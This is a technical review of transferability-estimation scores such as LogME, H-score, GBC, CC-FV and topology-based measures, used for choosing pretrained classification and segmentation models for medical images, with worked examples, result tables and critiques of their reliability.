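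### LogME

With 20 images and 512 features, a linear classifier can fit almost any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. The quality of the best fit therefore says nothing about the features. LogME, the score that You and colleagues introduced, deals with this by averaging over all possible linear models instead of picking the best one:

p(y | F) = ∫ p(w) p(y | F, w) dw.

The evidence is the probability of the target labels y given the image features F, averaged over the possible weights w of a linear model. The method assumes a Gaussian prior centred on zero for the weights, and Gaussian noise in the labels around the model's predictions. It chooses the spread of both Gaussians to maximise the evidence, then takes the logarithm and divides by the number of images.

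In a simplified case, four images are each labelled healthy or sick, so there are 16 possible sets of labels. If the features can fit all 16 equally well, each set gets an evidence of 1/16. If they can fit only four, each of those can get 1/4. LogME is therefore high when the true labels are among the few that the features make likely.

LogME has two built-in weaknesses. It treats classification as predicting the numbers 0 and 1, so it penalises predictions above 1 or below 0 even when the image is on the correct side of the boundary. It also scores features as they are before fine-tuning, as You and colleagues acknowledge, so it may undervalue a model whose features would improve a lot with training.

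LogME values are hard to interpret. *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness* (2023) points out that a user can't tell from a LogME of 1 whether transfer will be good or bad. In one of You and colleagues' own tests, four networks pre-trained without labels had values between 0.934 and 0.950, while their accuracy after fine-tuning ranged from 81.7% to 88.1%. LogME ranked the networks correctly, but a user couldn't have predicted the size of the accuracy gap from the values.

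### H-score

H-score measures how much of the variation in the features is variation between classes:

H = tr(Σ_f⁻¹ Σ_z).

Σ_f is the covariance matrix of the features, and Σ_z is the covariance matrix after replacing each image's features with its class average. Suppose there is one feature, with values of 1 and 3 for two healthy patients and 5 and 7 for two sick ones. The overall variance is 5. The class averages are 2 and 6, which have a variance of 4, so H is 4/5, or 0.8. With several features, the inverse of Σ_f prevents double counting, so ten copies of the same feature would still give 0.8.

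*Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (2025) describes a version of H-score divided by the score of the best possible features for the target, so that 1 means perfect transfer. This would be easier to interpret but doesn't change the ranking of models on a given target. *PACTran* (2022) argues that H-score is optimal only for a least-squares loss, which people rarely use to train classifiers.

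A more serious problem is that the H-score stops being informative when there are fewer images than features. The covariance matrix then has no inverse, so the original method uses a "pseudo-inverse" instead. As with the linear classifier above, some combination of the features can now match any labels perfectly, so H reaches its maximum, the number of classes minus one. With 20 scans, 512 features and two classes, almost every candidate would score exactly 1, even if the labels were shuffled. In a simulation with 1,000 features and ten classes, Ibrahim and colleagues found that small samples gave an H-score about 75 times too high. Claßen and colleagues computed seven scores on repeated samples of medical images and found that H-score was the least stable overall, while LEEP was the most stable on small samples.

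Ibrahim and colleagues' remedy is called shrinkage. It mixes the covariance matrix with a much simpler one, in which all features have the same variance and are unrelated, and a formula sets the proportions from the data. This wasn't enough when they compared nine ImageNet networks on everyday photographs, because the networks have different numbers of features. These are the correlations between the score and the accuracy after retraining the final layer on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes:

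| Version of H-score | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | −0.19 |
| With shrinkage | 0.02 |
| With shrinkage, all features reduced to 128 dimensions | 0.86 |

A hospital comparing different network designs should therefore reduce their features to the same number of dimensions before computing this score.

### GBC

The Gaussian Bhattacharyya Coefficient measures how much the classes overlap. It describes each class by a Gaussian in the model's feature space. For one feature with class means μ₁ and μ₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and average variance m = (σ₁² + σ₂²)/2, the distance between two classes is

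D = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / 8m + ½ ln(m / σ₁σ₂),

and their overlap is e^(−D). GBC is the sum of the overlaps between all pairs of classes with a minus sign in front, so values closer to zero are better. In the H-score example, both classes have a sample variance of 2, which gives D = 16/16 = 1 and an overlap of 0.37.

Estimating a full covariance matrix for each class would require far more images than most hospitals have. Pándy and colleagues need fewer images because they reduce the features to 64 dimensions and assume that each class spreads equally in all of them. In their tests on photographs, the score did well even with about 30 images per class. But 20 images can vary in at most 19 dimensions, so a set that small cannot support 64.

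The assumption of equal spread can also mislead. The second term of D is positive whenever two classes differ in spread, even if their means are identical, and it adds up over the 64 dimensions. Two classes with the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 would have an overlap of only 0.08, so GBC would rate them as well separated even though no linear final layer could tell them apart.

Pándy and colleagues compared nine ImageNet networks on eight sets of photographs. GBC had the highest average weighted tau, at 0.47, compared with 0.39 for LEEP, 0.22 for H-score and 0.15 for LogME. In an earlier, similar test with ten networks, Kaichao You and colleagues found that LogME's weighted tau was at least about 0.5 on every dataset. GBC and LogME each did best in the paper that introduced it, so these results don't establish which is better.

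### SFDA

The scores above all judge a model's features as they are, but fine-tuning changes the features. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Not All Models Are Equal*, try to imitate the change. Their score, Self-challenging Fisher Discriminant Analysis, works as follows:

1. Find the projection of the features that pushes the class averages apart and pulls the images within each class together. A regularisation term keeps the calculation stable.
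2. Compute the probability p that a simple classifier gives to each image's true label after this projection.
3. Make the task harder by moving each image towards the average of the other classes. An image with p = 0.9 moves a tenth of the way, and one with p = 0.3 moves 70% of the way.
4. Repeat the projection and classification on the moved images, and add up the logarithms of the new probabilities.

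SFDA is high if a linear projection can separate the classes, even after the method makes the difficult images harder to classify. The idea is sensible, but the projection overfits easily. With two classes it has only one dimension, and if there are more features than images, it can map every image of a healthy patient to one point and every image of a sick patient to another. Juodelyte and colleagues saw this with 200 chest X-rays. On both of their two-class tasks, SFDA gave all the source datasets the same score of 1.0, so it couldn't help choose between them. Claßen and colleagues found the same ties.

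### Each candidate needs its own features

The feature-based scores can compare models only if each model supplies its own features. Hossain and colleagues instead computed the scores on five chest X-ray datasets using features from a single network. Each dataset therefore has one value per score, whichever source a hospital might pair it with, so the value measures how easy the target is and can't rank the sources.

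Across the five datasets, a dataset's class separability in these features still correlated strongly (0.93) with the AUROC that models from the other four reached after adapting to it without labels. The average AUROC was 0.97 on the easiest dataset and 0.76 on the hardest, which came from clinics in rural Bangladesh. Datasets with clearly separated classes also tended to be worse sources (correlation −0.92). Five datasets are too few to rely on, and Hossain and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They also reported the best AUROC reached at any point in training, which a hospital without labels could not have identified. If the pattern holds, a dataset with very distinct classes may be a poor source even though it looks attractive.

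### Self-source bias

If transferability is judged only by how well a model's features already separate the target classes, the best source for any dataset would be the dataset itself. Juodelyte and colleagues call this self-source bias. They argue that favouring the target dataset is usually a mistake, because networks pre-trained on other data and then fine-tuned often do better than networks trained only on the target. The bias could matter to a hospital whose candidates include a model trained on its own older scans. It could matter even more if a public model's training data included some of the images used for scoring.

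The target can be a good source, however. For three abdominal CT tasks, Claßen and colleagues found that existing models trained only on the target dataset outperformed every model the team had fine-tuned. The margins were very small, and the training set-ups differed. These tasks also have about 13,000 to 35,000 training images, so there was less to gain from other data. The bias is probably most harmful when the target dataset is small. Claßen and colleagues also note that none of the scores indicates when a hospital would do better training on its own data alone.

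### Adding gradients to feature quality

Juodelyte and colleagues designed a two-component score that also accounts for how readily a model can change. Claßen and colleagues call it LPFU.

The score measures feature quality using neighbourhood component analysis, which learns a projection that brings images with the same label close together. The score then estimates the probability of each image's true label from the labels of its five nearest neighbours. Unlike SFDA, this doesn't require inverting a matrix or drawing a straight boundary between classes, so it should work better with few images.

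The method measures adaptability using gradients, which indicate how strongly training would change each part of the network. It takes triplets of images, two with the same label and one with a different label, and computes a loss that is high unless the two images with the same label are clearly closer together than the pair with different labels. It then divides the size of this loss's gradient in the second convolutional layer by its size in the first. The first layer serves as a baseline because early layers usually detect simple edges and change little. Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that a high ratio means the model can easily learn new local patterns, such as the subtle textures that often indicate disease.

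Each component is rescaled so that the worst candidate scores 0 and the best scores 1. The paper's text describes the final score as the sum of the two components, but its formula multiplies them, which can change the ranking. Suppose one candidate has a feature quality of 1.0 and an adaptability of 0.3, and another has 0.6 for both. The first candidate wins if the components are added (1.3 to 1.2), but the second wins if they are multiplied (0.36 to 0.30). A hospital reproducing the published results should check which version the paper's code uses.

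The rescaling also makes a candidate's score depend on which others are in the pool, so adding a fifth model can change the order of the other four. If there are only two candidates and each is better on one component, they tie whether the components are added or multiplied.

### Results on medical images

Juodelyte and colleagues first tested how well seven scores rank the source datasets for the 11 MedMNIST targets described earlier. Of the two scores not yet described, PARC measures whether images with different labels are also far apart in the feature space, and NCTI measures how close the features are to the tight, evenly spaced class clusters that networks tend to form at the end of training. For each target, they ranked the scores by weighted tau.

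LPFU had the best average rank, at 1.91, and NLEEP came second at 3.45. This gap of 1.54 could be due to chance, since average ranks had to differ by at least 2.792 to be statistically significant. LEEP, LogME and PARC were also too close to LPFU to rule out chance, and only NCTI and SFDA were clearly worse than LPFU.

LPFU's lead over NLEEP may still be real. The test is conservative because it compares all seven scores at once, and LPFU had a higher tau than NLEEP on 10 of the 11 targets, with an average of 0.52 against 0.41. But three of the targets are different slices through the same CT scans, and the researchers were testing their own method. They also never included a target among its own candidate sources, so the results don't show directly whether LPFU avoids self-source bias.

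The gradient component improved LPFU's ranking on seven targets. It worsened the ranking on the three where LPFU did poorly compared with the best score (retinal OCT and two of the CT tasks). LPFU's lowest tau was 0.11, for coronal CT slices, but the best and worst sources there differed by only 0.014 in AUROC, so a bad choice would have mattered little. On retinal photographs, where AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.86 across sources, LPFU's tau was 0.60.

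### Rankings that came out backwards

The researchers then used the same scores to predict which of nine network designs, all pre-trained on ImageNet, would do best on each medical target after fine-tuning. This time, five of the seven scores, including LPFU, mostly had negative correlations with the true performance, so networks with better scores tended to do worse.

Juodelyte and colleagues responded by turning these five scores upside down. For most of them they used 1 minus the score, and for LPFU they reversed each component before combining them. After that, most of the correlations were positive:

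| Score | Average rank for source datasets | Average rank for network designs | Reversed for network designs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPFU | 1.91 | 2.82 | Yes |
| NLEEP | 3.45 | 4.73 | Yes |
| LEEP | 3.91 | 2.91 | Yes |
| LogME | 4.00 | 4.91 | No |
| PARC | 4.00 | 4.09 | Yes |
| NCTI | 4.91 | 4.64 | Yes |
| SFDA | 5.82 | 3.91 | No |

Even with the reversal, the differences between the scores in the network test were small enough to be due to chance.

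The researchers could reverse the scores only because they had already fine-tuned all nine networks and knew how well each performed. A hospital that uses a score to avoid fine-tuning cannot know whether a high score predicts good or bad performance. Misreading the score can lead it to choose a much worse network. On images of skin lesions, the best network reached an AUROC of 0.929 and the worst 0.771.

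Nobody has a good explanation for the reversal. Differences in the number of features may contribute, as they did for H-score on photographs, but they can't fully explain it, because LEEP doesn't use features and had the same problem. LEEP does depend on how confident a network's predictions are, which may vary between designs for reasons unrelated to transfer. Reversing the scores wouldn't work in general. Chaves and colleagues, who also compared ImageNet networks on medical images, found that LogME was one of the best scores for brain tumours and breast tissue but had a negative correlation for skin lesions.

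For now, it makes sense to use these scores only to compare source datasets for a single network design. Choosing the design may not require a score. In Juodelyte and colleagues' results, a hospital that always chose ConvNeXt-Tiny, one of the newer networks in the test, would have had a regret of less than 0.01 on each of the 11 targets. This rule was found in hindsight and may not hold for other kinds of image, but none of the seven scores has yet proved more reliable.

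## Scoring segmentation models with labelled target images

A classification network reduces each scan to one list of features, while a segmentation network has a list for every pixel, or every voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent) in a CT or MRI scan. The segmentation network's encoder shrinks the scan step by step into coarse features, and its decoder expands them into a full-size map that assigns each voxel to a tissue. LEEP, GBC and similar scores can treat each voxel as a labelled example.

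Medical scans make this difficult, partly because most of a scan is background. Suppose a scan has 160 voxels along each side, about 4.1 million in total, and a lesion fills 5,000 of them. A useless model that gives the same output for every voxel would have a LEEP score of −0.009, close to the perfect score of zero, because nearly every voxel has the same label. Segmentation errors also tend to occur at the edges of a lesion or organ. A model may easily tell the middle of a tumour from distant healthy tissue and still draw the outline in the wrong place, which hardly affects an average over the whole scan.

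### Sampling pixels by class

Pándy and colleagues dealt with the background by sampling 1,000 pixels from each image, with pixels from rare classes proportionally more likely to be chosen. This improved every score they tried. In the example above, about half of the sample would come from the lesion, and the useless model would score −0.693, as it does in a balanced classification task.

Sampling also keeps the computation manageable, since 100 images can contain more than ten million pixels. *Transferability Estimation for Semantic Segmentation Task* (2021) instead draws pixels at random from the source and target images, computes the OTCE score, and averages it over several draws. This would work badly for small lesions, because 1,000 random voxels from the example scan would include only about one from the lesion.

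With 1,000 pixels per image, 20 scans provide 20,000 examples. That is far more than the number of features, so the covariance problems that affect H-score and GBC on small classification datasets mostly disappear. But neighbouring pixels are very similar, and the sample still comes from only 20 patients.

The approach worked fairly well on everyday images. Pándy and colleagues used 17 datasets, including street scenes, rooms and aerial photographs, and ranked the possible sources for each target. The average weighted tau was 0.63 for LogME, 0.59 for GBC and 0.53 for LEEP. GBC put the best source first for 65% of the targets.

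Balanced sampling can hide false alarms. Suppose a model finds the whole lesion in the example scan but also marks 1% of the background. It would classify 99.5% of a balanced sample correctly, but on the full scan it would wrongly mark about 41,000 voxels, eight times the size of the lesion, and its Dice would be 0.20. Fine-tuning might correct this, but a hospital considering direct transfer should measure Dice on whole scans.

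Agostinelli, Uijlings and colleagues (2021), in *Transferability Metrics for Selecting Source Model Ensembles*, brought the score closer to how researchers judge segmentation. They used LEEP's predictions to give each sampled pixel its most likely target label, then computed the overlap between predicted and true labels. The resulting score is less sensitive than LEEP to overconfident models. But they also sampled pixels by class, so their score could miss the same false alarms.

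### CC-FV

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Pick the Best Pre-trained Model*, designed a score specifically for medical segmentation. They reasoned that if a network's features suit a new task, the same tissue should produce similar features in different patients. The score, class consistency with feature variety (CC-FV), works as follows:

1. In each labelled scan, sample voxels from every foreground class, such as an organ or a tumour, and describe the features of each class by a Gaussian.
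2. For every pair of scans, compute the Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians for the same class. Average the distances over the pairs and add up the classes. The result, C, is the class consistency, and lower values are better.
3. Sample voxels from the whole scan, including the background, and measure how widely their features spread out. This is the feature variety, F.
4. Compute log(F/C) for several layers of the decoder and take the average.

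Suppose a model has one feature, whose values for lesion voxels have a mean of 4 in one scan and 4.5 in another, with the same standard deviation. The distance is 0.5. If another model's means are 4 and 7, the distance is 3, so its feature values for the lesion depend much more on the patient.

Consistency alone would reward a network that gave every voxel the same features, which would be useless. Feature variety is meant to prevent this. It treats the feature lists as points on a sphere that repel each other like electric charges, with an energy of

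E = Σ 1/‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖,

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different voxels i and j. F is the average of 1/E over the scans. Two points on opposite sides of a sphere of radius 1 are 2 apart, which gives E = 1 and F = 1. If they are only 0.1 apart, E is 20 and F is 0.05.

Neither part directly compares the lesion with the tissue around it. In principle, a model could score well even if tumour and healthy tissue had nearly identical features, as long as the tumour looked the same in every patient and other parts of the scan varied.

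Yang and colleagues tested CC-FV on five CT tasks from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a public collection of segmentation datasets. For each target, the candidates were networks that they had trained on the other four datasets, using two network designs. They fine-tuned all of the candidates to get the reference ranking. The weighted taus were:

| Target | CC-FV | GBC | LEEP | LogME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
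| Liver and tumours | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.60 | −0.16 |
| Lung nodules | 0.07 | −0.16 | 0.17 | −0.10 |
| Pancreas and tumours | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Spleen | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Colon cancer | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.58 | −0.23 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.02 |

CC-FV had the best average but came first only on the liver. GBC was slightly ahead on the pancreas and clearly ahead on the spleen and colon, but poor results on the other two targets lowered its average. With so few targets and candidates, CC-FV's lead of 0.09 could easily be due to chance. None of the scores was much use for lung nodules.

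The researchers also removed parts of CC-FV to see which ones mattered:

| Version | Average weighted tau |
|---|---|
| Full score | 0.50 |
| Consistency only | 0.47 |
| Variety only | −0.12 |
| One decoder layer instead of several | 0.43 |
| Bhattacharyya distance instead of Wasserstein | 0.35 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence instead of Wasserstein | 0.01 |

Consistency provided almost all of the useful information. Adding variety raised tau by 0.29 on the spleen, lowered it from 0.32 to 0.07 on lung nodules, and changed it little on the other three targets. Without the spleen, variety would have lowered the average. The choice of distance mattered more. Yang and colleagues explain that the two alternative distances are numerically unstable because they require the determinant or inverse of a large covariance matrix.

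### Leakage at the boundary

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Driven Transferability Estimation of Medical Foundation Models for Segmentation*, proposed a score that uses minimum spanning trees to assess boundaries directly. Such a tree connects a set of points with the shortest possible total length of links and no loops. One way to build it is to start with the shortest link and keep adding the next shortest link that joins two unconnected groups.

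Here the points are voxels, and the length of a link is the distance between their features. If the features suit the task, the tree should connect lesion voxels to each other and healthy voxels to each other, with few links between the two. This invented example has five voxels from the edge of a lesion and two models with one feature each:

| Voxel | Tissue | Feature in model P | Feature in model Q |
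|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Healthy | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Healthy | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | Lesion | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | Lesion | 7 | 5 |
| 5 | Lesion | 9 | 7 |

With a single feature, the tree links the voxels in order of their values. In model P the order is healthy, healthy, lesion, lesion, lesion, so one of the four links joins a healthy voxel to a lesion voxel. In model Q the order is healthy, lesion, healthy, lesion, lesion, so three of the four links do. The leakage rate is the share of links that join different tissues, which is 0.25 for P and 0.75 for Q. A patch that contains both tissues must have at least one such link, so P has the lowest leakage rate possible for this patch.

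The boundary part of the score is 1 minus the average leakage over many small patches along the edges of the labelled structures. It doesn't assume the features follow a Gaussian distribution, and it isn't affected by the large areas of background far from any edge.

The score also has a global part, which compares the feature tree with an ideal tree built from the labels. In this label tree, links within a tissue have zero length, and a link between tissues is as long as its feature distance, up to a cap. The global part is the negative of the difference between the two trees' total lengths, averaged over several decoder layers. In the example, P's feature tree has a length of 1 + 4 + 1 + 2 = 8 and its label tree a length of 4, so P scores −4. Q's trees have lengths of 6 and 1, so Q scores −5. P is better on this measure too, but only because of the scale of its features. If every feature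 value in P were doubled, its global score would fall to −8, although P would separate the tissues just as well.

Tang and colleagues combine the two parts by rescaling each to a 0 to 1 range across the candidates and taking a weighted average. They give the global part more weight when the task has more classes. The idea is that outlining many structures depends on the overall layout of the anatomy, while outlining a small lesion depends mainly on its edges.

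The results on four targets support this. The boundary part alone had a weighted tau of 0.81 for stroke lesions and 0.71 for multiple sclerosis lesions, compared with 0.12 and 0.33 for the global part. The global part did better on the arteries at the base of the brain, which the dataset divides into 13 segments (0.66 compared with 0.06), and on the chambers and muscle of the heart.

### The OpenMind test

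Tang and colleagues tested the score on foundation models, networks that learn general-purpose features from very large image collections. The seven candidates shared one network design and learned from the same collection, OpenMind, which contains about 114,000 unlabelled three-dimensional scans of the head and neck. They differed only in training method. For example, some learned to reconstruct hidden or distorted parts of a scan, and others learned to recognise whether two views came from the same scan.

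In July, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Driven Transferability Estimation for 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models*, published a revised version of the score and tested it on the same kinds of model. They added a seventh target, brain metastases. These are the weighted taus from the two papers:

| Target | Topology score, original | CC-FV, original | Topology score, July | CC-FV, July |
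|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis lesions | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Stroke lesions | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Head and neck tumours | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Brain arteries | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Brain metastases | not tested | not tested | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Heart | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Kidney and tumours (CT) | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.27 |

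The topology score had a better average than CC-FV both times, and CC-FV was ahead only on the heart. LogME, LEEP and GBC had negative averages in both papers, in contrast to their results on everyday images.

The individual values are much less reliable than they appear from the averages. The topology score's tau fell from 0.81 to 0.35 for stroke lesions and from 0.58 to 0.12 for the kidney. The revised method could explain some of this, but CC-FV's values also changed a lot, so differences in sampling, implementation or the reference rankings must have contributed. Tau is also very sensitive to mistakes at the top of a seven-model ranking. With the weights in the July paper, swapping only the best two models lowers it from a perfect 1 to 0.62.

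The results also depend on the score's settings. When Tang and colleagues fixed the weight of the global part at 0.3, tau for multiple sclerosis lesions was 0.97, but at 0.5 it was 0.29. In another check, increasing the number of boundary patches from 50 to 80 raised tau on the heart from 0.43 to 0.62 and lowered it on multiple sclerosis lesions from 0.33 to 0.05. A hospital would have no way of knowing which setting was right for its own task, although Tang and colleagues describe the score as robust to such changes.

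### What changed in July

The original weighting formula had two constants to set. The July version has none. If C is the number of classes, the weight of the global part is

α = tanh(½ log C) = (C − 1)/(C + 1).

This gives 0 for one class, 0.5 for three and 0.86 for 13. The background doesn't seem to count as a class, because the combined score has the same tau as the boundary part alone on both tasks with a single type of lesion. If so, the global part would have no influence for a hospital that only wants to outline stroke damage.

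The July paper also divides the global part by the length of the links, which removes the problem with feature scale. But its appendix describes keeping the original version because dividing made no difference to tau on two tasks. Anyone reproducing the results should check which version the code uses.

Tang and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples grows, the lowest error any classifier could achieve with the features is at most twice the leakage. They call leakage a lower bound on this error, but their theorem gives an upper bound. Low leakage is therefore a good sign, although the theorem assumes independent samples, and neighbouring voxels are not independent. The bound is also limited to the features before fine-tuning.

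The reported times are harder to interpret. In the original paper, scoring all seven models took an average of about 7 minutes on three targets, compared with 610 minutes for CC-FV and more than 3,000 for fine-tuning. In the July paper, the averages on four targets were 15 seconds for the topology score and 842 seconds for CC-FV. But CC-FV's time for the brain arteries is 1,050.5 minutes in the original paper and 1,050.5 seconds in the July paper, so one of the units is probably wrong. The July paper also reports that passing a dataset through a network takes 10 to 60 minutes, so the 15 seconds can't include that step. Even so, a few hours of scoring would be much quicker than 50 hours of fine-tuning.

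Tang and colleagues sampled 256 foreground and 2,560 background voxels per scan. For multiple sclerosis lesions, using about 10,000 foreground voxels and ten times as many background voxels gave the same ranking. They acknowledge that the trees need enough labelled scans and that the score may not work with only a few. The hospital with 20 outlined scans might have too few.

### An untrained decoder

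The OpenMind candidates are only encoders, because they were not trained to segment images. To get features at full resolution, Tang and colleagues attached a decoder with random weights from nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation network. They computed the global part of the score from this decoder and the boundary part from the encoder.

An untrained decoder can work because a random linear projection to enough dimensions roughly preserves the distances between points, so the spanning tree can stay the same. Expanding the features into more voxels also averages out some of the randomness. The mathematical argument covers linear projections, and a real decoder also has non-linear steps, but the experiments are consistent with it. In the original test by Tang and colleagues, three ways of choosing the random weights gave average taus of 0.68, 0.66 and 0.67 on three targets.

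However, an untrained decoder is a serious problem for LEEP. These encoders have no source classes, so the July paper takes the probabilities from the decoder's final layer, where the "classes" are random combinations of features.

The calculation also leaves out background voxels. When the task has only one foreground class, every remaining voxel has the same label. Each source class then predicts that label with probability 1, so LEEP is exactly zero for every model and can't rank them. Yet the July paper reports taus of −0.52 for multiple sclerosis lesions and −0.31 for stroke lesions. These values must come from rounding errors, the treatment of ties or a calculation that differs from the published description.

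LEEP's poor results on OpenMind are therefore not good evidence against using it for segmentation models that have trained decoders. LEEP's average tau was 0.39 in the Decathlon test, where the candidate models had learned to segment other organs.

### Shortlisting three models out of 23

A hospital doesn't need a perfect ranking if it can fine-tune a few models and compare them. *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well scores can be used to shortlist three of 23 candidates. The candidates were 21 pre-trained models, most of them trained on OpenMind, and two untrained networks. Seven different candidates ranked first on at least one of the nine segmentation tasks. One was the best for multiple sclerosis lesions but 21st for the brain arteries, so using the same model for every task would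 work badly.

Their own method, InsightRank, compares the models two at a time. Its rule depends on whether each model is a convolutional network, which builds up features from small neighbourhoods, or a transformer, which relates distant parts of the scan to each other:

- Between two convolutional networks, the winner is the one that more often places a voxel's features closest to the average for the correct tissue.
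- Between two transformers, the winner is the one with smaller feature values.
- Between a convolutional network and a transformer, the winner is the one whose features separate the tissues by a smaller margin.

The rule for mixed pairs is the opposite of what one would expect. The researchers chose all three rules because they worked during development, not because a theory predicted them. The rules ordered 65% to 75% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

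The fairest comparison uses four tasks that played no part in developing the rules. Regret here is the number of Dice points (hundredths) lost by fine-tuning the three shortlisted models and keeping the best, instead of fine-tuning all 23:

| Method | Weighted tau | Tasks with the best model in the top three | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| InsightRank | 0.55 | 3 of 4 | 0.16 |
| CC-FV | 0.37 | 0 of 4 | 1.25 |
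| GBC | −0.05 | 2 of 4 | 1.12 |
| LogME | −0.06 | 1 of 4 | 1.53 |
| H-score | −0.06 | 1 of 4 | 1.53 |
| Best average rank on other tasks | 0.37 | 0 of 4 | 1.13 |
| Three models at random | – | – | 1.75 |

Although CC-FV had a positive tau, its three-model shortlist missed the best model every time and did slightly worse than the three models with the best average rank on five other tasks. GBC had a negative tau but lower regret than CC-FV, because the order of the weaker models affects tau but not the choice of the top three.

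Tang and colleagues used a simplified version of CC-FV that ignores correlations between features, so the original might do better. They did not include the topology score. Two of the four tasks also have problems with their labels. In one, outlining a coronary vessel, 44 of 546 scans had no outline, and the researchers treated them as entirely background. On each of the other two tasks, InsightRank's shortlist included the best model.

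Even choosing three models at random lowered the Dice score by less than two points on average, so a good shortlist is useful mainly because it saves computation. On the seven tasks with complete records, fine-tuning all 23 candidates took 1,820 hours of computing time. Extracting features from every candidate and fine-tuning InsightRank's three choices took 258 hours, only 12 of which were for feature extraction.

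## Mapping transfer risk pixel by pixel

The segmentation scores described so far give each model a single number, which can hide poor transfer to part of an image when the model transfers well to the rest. Dong, Cong and colleagues (2020) encountered this problem with images from inside the gut in *What Can Be Transferred*. Their source images came from the stomach and their target images from the intestine, where cancers and ulcers look different. They argue that forcing a model to use source knowledge that doesn't carry over makes its outlines worse, which is negative transfer within an image.

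*Transfer Risk Map* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a map of where negative transfer is most likely. Fine-tuning then uses the map to make mistakes in risky places count more. The method is therefore for a hospital that has already chosen a source model and has some labelled scans.

### From LEEP to a weight for each pixel

The map uses LEEP, the score that measures how well a source model's outputs predict the target labels:

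1. Run the source model on all the labelled target images.
2. For each pixel coordinate, such as column 80 and row 100, collect the outputs and labels at that position from every image, and compute LEEP from them. Call the result t.
3. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 1: s = (t − min) / (max − min), where min and max are the lowest and highest LEEP on the map.
4. Turn each value into a weight, w = 10^s, which lies between 1 and 10.
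5. During fine-tuning, multiply the loss at each pixel (the penalty for a wrong prediction) by the weight at its coordinate. Add up the results over all pixels and divide by the number of foreground pixels.

A LEEP score of −0.1 means that the true label typically gets a probability of about 0.90, while a score of −1.1 means about 0.33.

| Coordinate | LEEP | Rescaled | Weight from the printed formula | Weight with the scale reversed |
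|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (easy) | −0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| B | −0.4 | 0.7 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| C (hard) | −1.1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The rescaling removes information about how good the model is overall. If every LEEP in the table were lower by 1, the weights would be the same. A hospital therefore can't use the maps to compare two models or to judge whether either is good enough. The weights also depend heavily on the coordinate with the most extreme LEEP. If a fourth coordinate had a LEEP of −5, the reversed weight of C would fall from 10 to 1.6.

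### The sign of the formula

The table has two columns of weights because the paper's formula contradicts its text. A higher LEEP means easier transfer, so the printed formula gives the largest weight to the easiest coordinate. But Duan and colleagues write that values near 1 mark pixels that are harder to transfer, and the method is meant to make the model concentrate on those pixels.

Taken literally, the formula would give a weight of 10 to the empty air in the corners of a brain scan. Every pixel there is background in every image, so LEEP is exactly zero, its highest possible value.

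The formula is probably a misprint. Bright areas in the paper's maps stand for high risk, and Duan and colleagues say the brightest follow the outlines of anatomical structures. The printed formula would instead make the air around the head brightest. *Transferable Mask Transformer* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same laboratory, also describes the group's earlier pixel weighting as focusing on regions with low transferability.

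However, the public record of *Transfer Risk Map* lists only one version, from February 2025, and no code. There doesn't seem to be a correction elsewhere, so readers can't confirm which weights the experiments used. Anyone implementing the method should use (max − t) / (max − min) in step 3.

### Why the images have to line up

Computing LEEP separately for each coordinate makes sense only if the same coordinate shows roughly the same anatomy in every image. This is plausible for brain scans aligned to a common template, but much less so for abdominal CT, where patients differ in size and position, or for datasets that mix images of left and right eyes.

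Duan and colleagues used a two-dimensional network, which processes a scan one slice at a time, and their map has width and height but no depth. Even with aligned brains, the formula therefore seems to combine slices from the top of the head with slices from the base of the skull, which may be a problem. They report that the maps show precise segmentation patterns after fine-tuning, which would be surprising for an average over many slices, so they may have computed those maps from single slices.

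Lesions are a further difficulty because they occur in different places in different patients. Suppose only one image in 100 has a lesion at some coordinate, and the source model misses it. LEEP is still −0.056, because the label is nearly always "healthy". At a coordinate where 30 images in 100 have a lesion, a model that misses all of them scores −0.61. The map therefore partly shows where lesions are common, whatever the source model has learned. Duan and colleagues did not compare it with a simple map of how often each coordinate belongs to the foreground, which would have shown how much LEEP adds.

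Other methods avoid shared coordinates. Zhang and colleagues group the pixels of each image into regions with similar features and train a second network to tell source regions from target regions. A region gets a low transferability value if it is easy to recognise as coming from the target. This method requires source images, and it may give a low value to a region that looks different but is easy to segment. *MetaPix* (2021) also requires source images. It trains a network to weight their pixels so that training on the weighted images reduces the error on target images.

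### How much the weighting helped

Duan and colleagues tested the map on two public collections of brain MRI. From iSeg-2019, they made six tasks, each to outline one of three tissues (grey matter, white matter or cerebrospinal fluid) on T1 or T2 scans. From FeTS 2021, they took six sets of tumour scans that differed in MRI sequence, institution or both. The task for each set was to label three parts of the tumour and the background. Within each collection, they fine-tuned a model from each task on each of the other five, which gives 30 pairs per collection. Only the tumour pairs involved a change of institution.

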